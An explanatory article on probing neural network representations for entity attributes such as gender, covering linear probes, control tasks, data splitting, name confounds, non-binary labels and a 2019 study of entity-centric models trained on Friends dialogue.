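# Probing neural representations for gender and other entity attributes, and how to interpret a failed probe

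## What is a probe, and what does it mean for a representation to encode gender?

In research on neural networks, a probe tests whether a simple procedure can predict some property of the input, such as the gender of a person in a text, from the numbers that the network computes internally. Researchers need probes because those numbers are not labeled. Even if a language model writes fluently about a woman called Nora, nobody can look at its internal state and point to where it holds the fact that Nora is a woman. If the procedure can tell women from men using only the network's numbers, then those numbers differ with gender. A failed probe is much harder to interpret. In 2019, for instance, models built to represent the characters of a TV series did little better than chance on the characters' gender, a result that could have several quite different explanations.

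### Representations

A neural network works on vectors, which are lists of numbers. A representation is the vector that the network computes or stores for a word, a text, a sound or an entity. An entity is a particular person or thing that language refers to, such as a named character. An attribute is a property of an entity, such as gender, occupation or birthplace, that has a set of possible values.

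Older language software gave every word one fixed vector. The program word2vec learned these vectors from a large body of text, so that words with similar neighbours ended up with similar numbers. Current language models are mostly transformers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes how they work. A transformer cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a starting vector for each. Every layer then adds to each vector the output of an attention block, which brings in information from other positions, and the output of a feed-forward block, which works on each position separately. The result is one vector per token per layer. The smaller version of BERT, a widely used model, has 12 layers, so a sentence of ten tokens yields 120 vectors of 768 numbers each, in addition to the ten starting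 vectors.

So "the representation of Nora" depends on which layer and token we choose. The choice matters more for names than for common words, because tokenisers often split names. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) found that the tokeniser of the model Pythia split 97% of the study's place and historical-figure names into two or more pieces, and used the vector at the last piece. Some systems avoid the problem by storing an entity embedding, a single learned vector for each entity. Wikipedia2Vec, which Barenholtz also used, has one for every Wikipedia article.

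### How a linear probe works

The researcher first freezes the network, so that nothing in it changes from here on, then runs the inputs through it, saves one vector per entity, and writes the known value of the attribute beside each vector. A classifier fitted to part of these pairs and scored on the rest is a trained probe. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared the classifiers to thermometers: the instrument has parameters of its own, but it must not disturb what it measures. Their probe computes softmax(W**h** + **b**), where **h** is the vector, W and **b** are the weights and offsets to fit, and softmax turns the resulting sums, one per class, into probabilities that add up to one. With two classes this reduces to logistic regression:

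P(woman | **h**) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(**w**·**h** + b)))

Here **w**·**h** is w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + …, a weighted sum of the vector's coordinates, which makes the probe linear. Fitting the probe means choosing the weights and offset that maximize the probability of the known labels.

Suppose, to take an invented case, that a network stores two numbers for each character of a series.

| Character | Gender | Vector | Role | **w**·**h** + b | P(woman) |
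|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | woman | (3, 1) | fitting | 2 | 0.88 |
| Beth | woman | (4, 2) | fitting | 2 | 0.88 |
| Cleo | woman | (2, 0) | fitting | 2 | 0.88 |
| Dan | man | (1, 3) | fitting | −2 | 0.12 |
| Eli | man | (2, 4) | fitting | −2 | 0.12 |
| Fred | man | (0, 2) | fitting | −2 | 0.12 |
| Gail | woman | (5, 2) | held out | 3 | 0.95 |
| Hana | woman | (3, 3.5) | held out | −0.5 | 0.38 |
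| Ivan | man | (1, 4) | held out | −3 | 0.05 |
| Jon | man | (2, 3) | held out | −1 | 0.27 |

Neither coordinate is enough by itself, because Cleo and Eli share a first coordinate of 2, and Beth and Fred share a second coordinate of 2. The difference between the coordinates does separate the six characters in the fitting set. Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights uses this difference, giving the two coordinates weights of equal size and opposite sign. The table uses **w** = (1, −1) and b = 0.

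The perfect score on those six proves little, because a probe with enough coordinates can fit even arbitrary labels. Researchers measure this with control tasks, in which they train the same probe on made-up labels. The better test is the four held-out characters, where the probe gets three right, an accuracy of 75%, if it predicts "woman" whenever the probability exceeds one half. The baseline is 50%, which is the accuracy one can reach without the representation, by guessing or by always choosing the most common value.

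Accuracy depends on where the cut-off lies. Hana falls on the wrong side of it, although she scores higher than either man. AUC doesn't depend on the cut-off. It is the probability that the probe scores a random member of one class above a random member of the other, so 0.5 is chance. Here the woman scores higher in all four pairs of a held-out woman and a held-out man, so the AUC is 1. Unbalanced classes are also less likely to inflate AUC than accuracy. In a cast that is 90% male, a probe that always answers "man" has an accuracy of 90% but an AUC of 0.5.

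Four cases are far too few. Coin tosses would get at least three right 31% of the time, so on accuracy this would count as a failed probe, meaning one whose held-out score is indistinguishable from the baseline.

### Read-outs without training, and behavioural tests

One can also read out gender without training a probe. Suppose the invented network has vectors for words in the same space as its characters, with "woman" at (4, 4) and "man" at (1, 1). An untrained read-out assigns each character to the nearer word. Among the first six characters, it gets Beth, Dan and Fred right and the other three wrong, which is chance accuracy, even though the linear probe separates the same six vectors without error. The read-out fails because the nearer word depends only on the sum of a character's coordinates, while gender is encoded in the difference between them.

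An untrained read-out cannot memorise anything, so its successes are easy to believe. But it relies on the attribute lying along the line between the chosen words, which it may not. Barenholtz found a case where this assumption holds fairly well. He took stories in which a character feels one of twelve emotions that the text never names, and represented each story by the average of its word vectors. He then scored each story against a direction made from the emotion words alone, such as the vector for "grief" minus the mean of the other eleven. These directions achieved a substantial share of the performance of directions built from labelled stories.

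A behavioural test examines a model's output rather than its vectors. With a chat model, the researcher can simply ask questions. With older models that fill in blanks, the usual method, proposed by Kurita and colleagues in 2019 and described by Stańczak (2023) in *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias*, is to write a template such as "PERSON is a programmer" and compare the probabilities that the model gives to "he" and "she". Limisiewicz and Mareček (2022), in *Don't Forget About Pronouns*, refined this comparison into a score. They took the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "he" to that of "she" with the occupation visible, then subtracted the same quantity with the occupation masked. Averaged over the three models they tested, "nurse" scored −1.84 and "carpenter" +0.87.

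Wording can distort such a test. Stańczak gives an example from Spanish, which has two verbs for "to be". A template with *estar* favours adjectives for temporary states, so a sentence meant to say that a politician is good may instead mean that he is attractive. A model that shows no sign of an attribute under one prompt may also still encode it internally.

### The first probes, 2015 to 2018

Gupta, Boleda and colleagues (2015) ran the first large test of whether vectors encode attributes of entities. In *Distributional vectors encode referential attributes*, they used 1,000-dimensional word2vec vectors for 260 countries and 1,645 cities, and fitted a separate logistic regression for every attribute that the knowledge base FreeBase listed often enough. They split the data by entity, so each probe was tested on entities that were not in its training data. On yes-or-no attributes, such as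 membership of the World Bank, accuracy was 0.90 for countries, against a baseline of 0.86, and 0.99 for cities, against a baseline of 0.97.

Those margins look small because most attributes are false of most places, so always answering "no" is nearly always right. The F-score shows the gain better because it depends on finding the true cases. For countries, it rose from 0.13 to 0.51.

Gupta and colleagues reported an early example of a failed probe. International calling codes were easy to predict because neighbouring countries have similar ones, but the probe did slightly worse than the baseline on the numeric codes that the standards body ISO assigns to countries. Gupta and colleagues explained that the ISO codes follow a roughly alphabetical order, which doesn't affect how people write about a country. The sensible reading of this failure is that the vectors contained no information about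 the codes, and this argument about the training text supports that reading in addition to the score.

They left people for future work. Barenholtz has since applied the method to 37,539 historical figures, and the averaged word vectors of their names predicted their year of death with an R² (the share of variance explained) of 0.42 to 0.57.

Between 2016 and 2018 the same procedure became a standard way to examine neural networks, under several names. Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016), in *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, trained classifiers to recover a sentence's length, its words and their order from a single vector. Plain averages of word vectors predicted length with 45% to 65% accuracy, against a baseline of 20%. This surprised them, and the explanation was that an average of many vectors tends to have a smaller norm than an average of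 few. They also stated the premise behind negative results, which is that a vector does not encode a property if one cannot train a classifier to predict the property from it. In brackets they softened this to "not encoded in a useful way".

Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017), in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*, drew a similar inference about a network that read sums such as "ten minus (five plus three)" word by word. They tested whether it kept a running total or stored partial results for later. Linear classifiers followed the running total closely on long sums (a correlation of 0.95) and the partial results poorly (0.52), so they concluded that the network did something like keeping a running total. They chose linear classifiers so that the classifier would read out the information rather than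 compute it. In their account, low accuracy suggests that the hidden state does not represent the information.

Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) were more careful in *What you can cram into a single \$&!#\*, vector*. They ran ten tests, each with 100,000 training sentences, and took success to mean that the encoder stored "readable" information. They used a classifier with a hidden layer so that it could detect information that a weighted sum would miss.

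### Present, readable and used

"Encoded" has three senses in this literature, and writers often conflate them when discussing failed probes. An attribute is present if the vector contains any information about it, readable if a given kind of probe can extract that information, and used if the network's output depends on it.

A representation can contain information that is hard to read. Alain and Bengio illustrate this by printing a picture of a lion twice, once as an image and once as the raw bytes of the file. The bytes contain at least as much information, but a person can recognize the lion only in the image. In ResNet-50, a network that classifies photographs, they found that the error of a linear probe fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block. The information had become easier for the probe to read, even though a later layer cannot contain more information about the photograph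 than the layer it is computed from.

Conneau and colleagues trained one encoder to compress a sentence into a vector from which a second network could reproduce it, so the vector should have retained information about the words. But their probe identified which of 1,000 words a sentence contained only 17.5% of the time, compared with 88.8% for the same architecture with random weights. They suggested that the vector might encode the words in a form too complex for their probe. That is plausible, but the low score would also be consistent with an encoder that dropped some of the words and left the second network to guess them.

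The arithmetic network may encode readable information that it doesn't use. Hupkes and colleagues noticed a unit whose activation changed sharply whenever the network had to switch from adding to subtracting. The current operation could be read from this unit, but the unit's weight in the final answer was close to zero. The unit may still have influenced the answer through other units, so the example is only suggestive.

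A network can also use gender information that a probe fails to read, if the probe is of the wrong kind. If the invented network picks "she" or "he" by subtracting a character's second coordinate from the first, its output depends entirely on gender, but the untrained read-out still scores at chance.

To show that a model uses the gender information in a representation, one has to change the representation and check whether the output changes. Limisiewicz and Mareček found the dimensions of BERT's representations that encoded gender stereotypes about occupations and removed them from the top layer. Across 104 gender-neutral occupations, the model's average squared preference for one pronoun over the other fell from 0.504 to 0.136. Its accuracy at predicting words in general also fell, from 52.6% to 47.9%, which suggests that the removed dimensions encoded other information too.

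### Which gender?

The word "gender" covers at least five attributes in these studies. Suppose a man writes in German about a girl who repairs engines. The noun *Mädchen* ("girl") is grammatically neuter, but its meaning is female, and so is the person it refers to. The author is male, and the occupation of mechanic is stereotypically male.

Grammatical gender sorts nouns into classes that are marked on the words that agree with them. In Stańczak's example sentence about a stork building a nest, the German and Polish words for "stork" are masculine and the words for "nest" are neuter, whatever the bird's sex. Spanish and Hindi have two such classes, and some Bantu languages have dozens. A probe trained on grammatical gender learns mostly from nouns for things that have no gender in any other sense, so there is no reason to expect the direction it finds to separate women from men.

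Lexical gender is part of the meaning of words such as "father" or "waitress". Referential gender is the gender of whoever the speaker is talking about, and English shows it mainly in pronouns. Words like "doctor" and many names, such as "Robin", don't specify a gender, so a model has to get the person's gender from the rest of the text. For a named character, referential gender is the relevant kind.

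The gender of an author or speaker differs again in that the text may never mention it, so researchers often have to infer the labels. In Stańczak's work on ambassadors, the words "mother to three children" in a profile were enough to label its owner a woman. Labels also limit what any of these probes can find. Most of the 304 papers Stańczak surveyed on gender bias in language technology treated gender as having two values, and a probe fitted to two labels will assign one of them to a non-binary person.

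An occupation's gender stereotype is an association between words and need not be true of any particular person. Limisiewicz and Mareček probed for it separately from what they call factual gender, which a pronoun reveals. At the top layer of all three models, the factual gender probe correlated with the true values at 0.93 or better. The stereotype probe reached 0.95 in the large BERT and 0.88 in the smaller one, but only 0.45 in ELECTRA. Someone who ran only the stereotype probe on ELECTRA might have reported that the model encodes gender weakly, even though the pronoun's gender was almost perfectly readable from the same layer.

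## How is a test for gender or another entity attribute built?

Once researchers have decided which attribute they mean, they choose the people, the labels, the sentences, the vectors, the data split, the probe and the baselines. A mistake in any of these choices can make the probe succeed or fail for reasons that have little to do with the network. For example, to test whether a language model encodes the referential gender of real people, a researcher might take 2,000 people from Wikidata, a database that volunteers edit, put each name at the end of ten neutral sentences such as "Yesterday we talked about Evelyn Waugh", and save the model's vector at the last token of the name.

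### People and labels

Wikidata stores facts as properties with values, so a program can look up "sex or gender" for thousands of people. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) built a similar test for the Pythia models. When several people shared a name, they kept the one with the most Wikidata properties, as a rough guide to which person a text is likely to refer to. They searched a large text collection for the names and dropped any that appeared only once. Filtering out obscure people makes a failed probe easier to interpret, because a model that was never trained on text about a person can only predict that person's gender from the name.

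Language models can also supply labels. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) asked Claude for lists of people with their gender, birthplace, religion and other attributes, and dropped anyone with an "unknown" among the answers. *Polyglot or Not?* (2023) gave ChatGPT only a list of names and asked for the gender of each. Labelling from names alone is risky for a probing study because ChatGPT may guess from the first name if it doesn't recognise the person. A probe that reads only the first name will then seem to have found the person's gender.

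For most other attributes, the researcher also has to choose a comparison group. Gurnee and colleagues use politicians as an example. A probe trained to distinguish politicians' names from random words may detect only that a word refers to a person. If it is trained to distinguish politicians from other people, it may detect anything political, including the name of a party.

### Sentences, tokens and layers

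The sentences must be neutral because a transformer mixes information from the context into the vector for the name. An, Baumler and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, found that the vector of a first name shifted towards the female end when the sentence mentioned a nurse, and towards the male end when it mentioned a comedian. For their main measurements, they put each of 470 first names into the same 240 sentences from Wikipedia and averaged the vectors for each name, so the sentences affected all names in much the same way.

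Gurnee and colleagues instead used unedited passages of up to 128 tokens that end with the name. The probe can then pick up gender from an earlier word such as "she" or "actress". This can test whether a model follows gender through a text, but it doesn't show that the model has stored the person's gender.

Researchers usually probe the last token of the name because a left-to-right model hasn't processed the whole name before then. BERT uses context from both directions, so any words after the name must be neutral too. The alternative is pooling, usually by averaging the vectors of several tokens. Gurnee and colleagues warn that an average over a French text can't distinguish a feature for French nouns from one for French verbs. Pooling can also hide information that is present, as can probing the wrong layer.

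Researchers commonly fit one probe per layer and report the best score. With 32 layers, the highest test score will be partly luck, so they should choose the layer using a set of people separate from the test set.

Mistakes in preparing the text can ruin a test. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) describes a probe for conflicts between what a model remembers and what it has just read. The probe failed on one Mistral model, with an AUC of 0.534 (confidence interval 0.48 to 0.59), and retraining it gave the same value. The cause was that the software had inserted the start-of-input marker twice. Correcting this changed both the AUC and the choice of layer, but the paper does not interpret the new score because it lacked a proper baseline for that model.

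### Splitting the data

Ten sentences for each of 2,000 people give 20,000 vectors. If the researcher shuffles these and sets aside a fifth for testing, almost everyone in the test set will also be in the training set, in other sentences. The ten vectors for Evelyn Waugh are likely to be very similar, so a probe can memorise that vectors like these belong to a man. It will then classify the held-out ones correctly without finding anything that distinguishes men from women in general.

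Each person and each first name therefore has to be in either the training set or the test set, but not both, or the probe can learn a list of names. The same applies to sentence templates. If the researcher collected the sentences from real text, some may occur mostly with women, so the probe could infer gender from the sentence. In the example, every person appears in every sentence, which rules this out, but new sentences still test whether the probe works with other wording.

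Holding out both people and sentences reduces the usable data. If the researcher holds out a fifth of the people, grouped by first name, and two of the ten sentences, the training set has 1,600 × 8 = 12,800 vectors and the test set has 400 × 2 = 800. The researcher must discard the remaining 6,400, which pair a training person with a test sentence or a test person with a training sentence.

Leakage between the training and test sets usually inflates a probe's score, but it can also produce a false failure. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* used paired data, with each example appearing once with a conflict and once without. A random split put the two members of many pairs in different sets, so a test vector closely resembled a training vector with the opposite label. Accuracy at one layer was 0.244, far below chance. When the split kept pairs together, accuracy was 0.56 at that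 layer and about 0.88 at the best layer. A gender probe would have the same problem if it used pairs of sentences that differ only in "he" and "she" and split them at random.

### When the name gives the answer

Holding out first names stops the probe from memorising them, but the network may already have learned that Nora is usually a woman's name. To measure this effect, An and colleagues labelled their 470 names by whether more than half of the Americans with that name are women, and fitted a logistic regression to 70% of the name vectors. On the other 30%, accuracy was between 66% and 77% in the four models they tested, compared with 47% to 56% for a probe that used only a random direction in the vectors. The names did not refer to particular people, and some were ambiguous and therefore hard to classify.

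Other attributes have the same problem. In *E-BERT*, Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019) had BERT fill in the native language of French-speaking actors. It answered "French" for Jean Marais and "Italian" for Daniel Ceccaldi, as someone might who had only the sound of the names to go by. To see how much such guesses contributed, they took a standard set of factual questions and deleted those where the answer was part of the name ("Apple Watch" is made by Apple) or where BERT associated the person's name with the right answer. BERT's accuracy fell from 29.2% to 20.2%. When they replaced the name with an entity embedding, accuracy fell only from 29.1% to 28.2%. These were fill-in-the-blank questions rather than trained probes, but a probe can exploit a name in the same way.

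Testing the probe on people with unisex names helps show whether it relies on names. "Robin" is a weak clue to gender, so a probe that separates the women called Robin from the men must be using something other than the first name. People whose first names are usually given to the other gender are even more informative. Evelyn Waugh was a man, and a probe that classifies him as a woman is probably relying on his first name. Such people are rare, however. An and colleagues also found few ambiguous names that met their other criteria.

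The researcher can also fit a probe to only the letters of each first name, using the same people and the same split. If spelling alone gives 85% accuracy and the model's vectors give 86%, there is little evidence that the model encodes anything about the people themselves. A stricter baseline predicts gender from the share of women among everyone with that first name, since the model may encode that Ruth is a woman's name even when the spelling gives no hint.

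Gurnee and colleagues read only the surname tokens, to weaken the link with the first name. This may help less than it seems to, because attention can carry information from the first name to the surname's position.

The confound also affects how to interpret a failed probe. If ordinary first names alone allow 66% to 77% accuracy, it is surprising for a probe to perform at chance on full names, and the first thing to look for is a fault in the test.

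### Class imbalance

*Gender Identity in Pretrained Language Models* (Knupleš, Falenska and Miletić, 2024) reports that Wikidata lists 60.9% of its people as male and 21.1% as female. Among those two groups, a probe that always answers "man" is right 74% of the time. An and colleagues got the same accuracy for names in Mistral, where a random direction gave 55%. An accuracy of 74% is therefore a clear success in their test, but on the Wikidata groups it is no better than always answering "man".

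Imbalance can also distort the fitting. When most training examples are men, a probe can raise the probability of most labels by shifting its offset towards "man", and its errors then fall mainly on women. Gurnee and colleagues avoided this by using equal numbers of women and men. Researchers can also give each woman more weight in the fitting. When evaluating the probe, they can report AUC or the F-score, which is 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of people labelled as women who are women and R is the share of women the probe labels correctly.

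### Control tasks and selectivity

A high score can still come from a probe that has learned the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They worked on part-of-speech tagging, in which the probe assigns each word in a sentence one of 45 tags such as "noun" or "adjective". Their procedure has four steps:

1. Draw a random tag for every distinct word in the vocabulary, with common tags more likely than rare ones.
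2. Give that tag to every occurrence of the word. If "dog" draws "preposition", it is a preposition in every sentence.
3. Train the same kind of probe on the same vectors with these tags, and score it on held-out sentences.
4. Subtract this control accuracy from the accuracy on the real tags. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

The tags are arbitrary, so the probe can only predict them correctly by identifying each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang used vectors from the first layer of ELMo, a language model that predates BERT.

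| Probe | Real tags (%) | Control tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large probe was a tenth of a point more accurate on the real tags, but it memorised far more of the arbitrary ones. Shrinking its hidden layer barely reduced its accuracy on the real tags. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, was then the most popular way to restrain a probe, but it didn't reliably help.

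To make control labels for people, the researcher would draw a random gender for each person and keep it through all ten sentences. But as Hewitt and Liang note, a probe can beat chance on control labels only for words that it saw in training. If each person appears in only the training set or only the test set, control accuracy will be about 50% for any probe, and selectivity will be about the real accuracy minus 50 points. To measure how much the probe can memorise, the researcher needs a second split with the same people in both sets but different sentences.

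A variant that shuffles labels within groups helps with the name confound. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which hidden states from a chain of reasoning would work when patched into a model. States from early in the chain worked more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising a state's position. To control for this, the paper shuffled the labels among states at the same position. The real probes beat this control by an average AUC margin of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in another. The researcher could likewise shuffle gender labels among people who share a first name. This preserves any link between name and gender, so any margin over the control has to come from something else about the people.

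*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still presents selectivity as the remedy for probes that succeed too easily, but selectivity doesn't help explain why a probe fails. A probe that scores 50% on both the real and the control labels has a selectivity of zero, whether the vectors lack information about gender or encode it in a form the probe can't use.

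Choosing probes for their selectivity may cause failures, because the most selective probes tend to be the weakest. Hewitt and Liang's second task was to find the word on which each word depends grammatically. A bilinear probe, the counterpart of a linear probe for pairs of words, reached 89.0%, while a probe with two hidden layers reached 93.9%. The larger probe still scored higher after tuning for selectivity. Hewitt and Liang concluded that a bilinear function can't extract some of the information about sentence structure.

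### Should the probe be simple?

The argument for simple probes is that a flexible enough probe, with enough data, can learn any task from vectors that preserve the input. In an extreme example from Gurnee and colleagues, a "probe" consisting of GPT-3 itself, running on word vectors, could find almost any property, whether or not the vectors represent it. They add that even a linear probe can do some of the computation itself. If a network encodes "red" and "triangle" separately, a weighted sum of the two may look like a feature for red triangles.

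The argument against linear probes is that they can miss information a network represents. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a network trained to predict moves in the board game Othello. Researchers could read the state of the board from it with non-linear probes but not with linear ones, and they confirmed the finding by changing the network's internal state. Later work found that a linear probe succeeds if the pieces are labelled as the current player's or the opponent's, so the earlier linear probes had failed because the researchers labelled the pieces as black or white.

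*Is Probing All You Need?* (2023) proposes doing without trained probes. It took words that BERT associates with one gender, such as "captain" and "lipstick", and applied a method for removing gender from their vectors. A linear probe's accuracy fell from 99.95% to 48.7%, which would normally mean that the gender information was gone. But two measures that require no training changed little. One, which compares how strongly the words are associated with career and with family, fell from 1.17 to 1.13. The other, the correlation between a word's gender bias and the share of biased words among its 100 nearest neighbours, fell from 0.638 to 0.601.

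The paper concludes that untrained tests are generally superior. The experiment supports a narrower claim, because the removal method was designed to defeat linear classifiers, and a non-linear probe might also have found the remaining gender information. Untrained tests can also fail where a linear probe succeeds, as they did with the invented cast of characters.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for baselines but objects that control tasks remove the ambiguity of language. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same tag, so the best possible model only memorises. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found another problem. Its method, which reads out a property through a prompt, scored 74.48% on control tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. Ranked by this gap, called selectivity, it would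 be the worst probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested it was the best. The paper's explanation is that control accuracy depends on the representation as well as the probe.

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with description length, and says this removes the need to tune probes for selectivity. According to *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020), selectivity and the rival measure from *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* have very similar errors if both use the same loss function, so using either should lead to similar choices of probe.

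Much of the disagreement over which probe to use comes from different senses of "encoded". Someone who asks whether gender is present should use the strongest probe the data allow, and someone who asks whether it is easily readable should use a simple one. After a failure, it makes sense to run both. *Refit the Probe* (2026) did this with networks trained on small formal tasks. Where the linear probe scored only 0.560 and 0.572, a probe with a hidden layer scored 0.525 and 0.517, so the low scores were not due to the probe being linear. If the larger probe succeeds on held-out people, and the name alone can't explain its success, the information was present and the linear probe missed it.

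### More than two genders

A good split and a good probe can't make up for labels that leave people out. In 2022, Lauscher and colleagues tested whether language models encode the gender of a text's author, using two classes. Knupleš and colleagues repeated the experiments with five classes: trans women, trans men, cis women, cis men and non-binary people. (A cis, or cisgender, person identifies with the gender assigned at birth.) They knew of no corpus with these labels for authors, so they built one from transcripts of YouTube videos.

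Knupleš and colleagues started from American and British YouTubers on Wikidata, and kept cisgender people only if they matched a transgender or non-binary person in citizenship, age and online fame. The final corpus has 6,172 transcripts by 168 speakers. Only six speakers are trans men, while 79 are cis men. To balance the classes, the researchers cut the transcripts into segments of up to 256 tokens and sampled 6,478 from each group, the number available for trans men. They averaged the last-layer vectors of each segment in eight language models and trained a probe with one hidden layer on these averages.

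The best models distinguished cis men from cis women with an F-score of 0.81, in line with the earlier work. With five classes, where guessing gives 0.2, almost all scores exceeded 0.5 and the best reached about 0.7. Cis women and non-binary people were the hardest to identify. The best model often confused cis men and cis women with each other, and it misclassified some speakers from every other group as non-binary.

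The probe might have been recognising individual speakers. To check this, Knupleš and colleagues masked the words typical of each speaker, about 14% of all tokens, and the scores fell by only about 0.05. But they split the data by segment and describe no test on new speakers, so the probe could still have used a speaker's style. The six trans men contributed over 1,000 segments each on average, and the cis men about 80. If the probe relied mainly on recognising speakers, cis men should have been the hardest group to classify, but they were among the easier ones. Speaker recognition therefore can't explain the whole pattern, though it may have raised the scores of the smaller groups.

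The labels come from Wikidata's editors rather than from the speakers. Four people had two values for gender, possibly because nobody had removed an entry from before a transition, and Knupleš and colleagues kept the more recent one. Wikidata also lists very few people outside the two large classes. At the rates they report, a random sample of 2,000 people would contain, on average, fewer than one person listed as a trans woman, a trans man or non-binary, so a probe could fail on all of these groups without visibly changing its overall score.

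## What did the gender test of entity-centric dialogue models find?

In *What do Entity-Centric Models Learn?*, Aina, Silberer and colleagues (2019) studied two models that store one vector for each character in the TV series *Friends*. Researchers had proposed such "entity-centric" models because keeping the information learned about each person in one place should make it easier to work out whom a word like "she" refers to. The two models did this better than a comparable network without the stored vectors, but when Aina and colleagues looked for the characters' gender in the vectors, the best score was 0.61, against a baseline of 0.50.

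### Linking words to characters

The models' task came from a 2018 competition, which Choi and Chen (2018) describe in *SemEval 2018 Task 4*. They took fan transcripts of 448 scenes from the first two seasons of *Friends* and marked 15,709 mentions, which are words such as "she", "mom" or "Judy" that refer to a person. A system receives the dialogue, the speaker of each line and the position of every mention, and must choose the right character for each mention from a list of 401. When Joey says to Ross "I think you love her", the answers are Joey for "I", Ross for "you" and a third character for "her".

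The list contains no facts about the characters, so a system has to learn about them from the dialogue. Gender should help, because "her" rules out every man in the scene. But 44% of the mentions in the test scenes are first-person pronouns, and to resolve "I" or "my" a system only needs to know who is speaking.

Mentions are also spread very unevenly across characters. Six main characters account for two thirds of the 13,280 mentions in the training scenes. The other 366 characters in those scenes average about 12 mentions each, and 29 of the 401 characters overall appear only in the test scenes. Choi and Chen therefore used two scores. Accuracy is the share of mentions a system resolves correctly, and it depends mostly on the main characters. Macro F1 averages the F-scores of all characters, so a minor character counts as much as Rachel.

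### Three models

The baseline model, BiLSTM, is a recurrent network, which reads a text word by word and updates a list of numbers, its hidden state, at each word. One half runs forwards and the other backwards, so the hidden state at each word can reflect the text on both sides. For every word, the network receives a word2vec vector of 300 numbers and a vector of 150 numbers for the speaker. At a mention, the model computes 401 scores, one per character, each a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state.

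The second model, EntLib, adapts the "entity library" with which Aina, Silberer and colleagues (2018), in *AMORE-UPF at SemEval-2018 Task 4*, had won on macro F1 over all characters. The library is a table with one entity embedding of 150 numbers for each character. The model resolves a mention in four steps:

1. The recurrent network computes the hidden state **h** at the mention, as in the baseline model.
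2. A learned linear map turns it into a query, **q** = W**h** + **b**, which also has 150 numbers.
3. The model computes the cosine between **q** and every entity embedding. The cosine is 1 if two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.
4. It sets negative cosines to zero, applies softmax and chooses the character with the highest probability.

The same table supplies the speaker vectors at the input. Joey's embedding enters the network whenever he speaks, and the query has to match that embedding whenever someone mentions him. The table stays fixed after training, so it could hold lasting properties of a character, such as gender, but not where the character is in a particular scene.

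EntNet, the third model, adds a second vector for each character that can change during a scene. This vector starts as a copy of the entity embedding, and after every word the model adds new information to the vectors of the characters that match the query. These vectors barely changed, and Aina and colleagues could switch off the updates during testing without lowering the score. EntNet therefore relied on a fixed embedding for each character, like EntLib.

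| Model | Macro F1, all characters | Accuracy, all characters | Macro F1, main characters | Accuracy, main characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM | 34.4 | 74.6 | 85.0 | 83.5 |
| EntLib | 49.6 | 77.6 | 84.9 | 84.2 |
| EntNet | 52.5 | 77.5 | 84.8 | 83.9 |

BiLSTM, EntLib and EntNet each have 3.3 to 3.4 million parameters, so size doesn't explain the gap in macro F1. They do about equally well on the main characters. The gap comes from the minor characters, on whom BiLSTM's accuracy drops steeply. The difference between EntLib and EntNet is not statistically significant.

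### Where the improvement came from

In their 2018 paper, Aina and colleagues had already suggested a simple explanation for these gains that doesn't depend on what the embeddings contain about each character. To resolve "I", the network can pass the speaker's vector straight through to the query. In EntLib this gives the right answer for every speaker whose vector differs from the others, even if the vector still has its initial random values. BiLSTM has to learn separately for each speaker which of the 401 outputs to choose, and it has too few examples for minor characters.

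The 2019 analysis supports this. When Aina and colleagues gave the model two tables, one for speakers and one for the people mentioned, it did worse on first-person pronouns but hardly any worse on other mentions. The rest of the improvement came largely from the extra layer that computes the query. Without that layer, the hidden state has to both keep track of the dialogue and predict the current answer. In EntLib, the average cosine between two mentions of the same character was 0.24 in the hidden state and 0.48 in the query, compared with 0.34 in BiLSTM's hidden state. Variants that replaced the cosine comparison with an ordinary layer did almost as well.

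The character embeddings may not be entirely arbitrary. Aina and colleagues calculated the similarity between each pair of characters' embeddings and between the word vectors of their names. For the main characters, the two sets of similarities had a rank correlation of 0.82 in EntLib and 0.92 in EntNet. If the word vectors for "Rachel" and "Monica" are closer to each other than to the one for "Ross", as one would expect of word2vec, the embeddings of these characters probably share some of that pattern. But the main-character correlations are based on only 21 pairs, and the correlations over all characters were just 0.13 and 0.16.

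### Identifying a character from a description

To test whether the embeddings encoded facts about the characters, Aina and colleagues linked 93 of the 401 characters to their entries in Friends Central, a fan encyclopedia, and extracted gender, job and family relations. A program then wrote 231 descriptions of 66 characters, such as "This person is the brother of Monica Geller" or "This person is a paleontologist and a man". Each description combined up to three properties that together fit only one character. Without retraining, the models had to identify which character "person" referred to in each description, with the speaker set to "unknown".

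EntLib named the right character for 2.2% of the descriptions (five), EntNet for 1.3% (three) and BiLSTM for 0.4% (one). Guessing among the 66 characters would get 1.5% right, or three or four descriptions. EntLib's five correct answers mean little, because a model that always named the same character could also get five if that character had slightly more descriptions than the average of 3.5.

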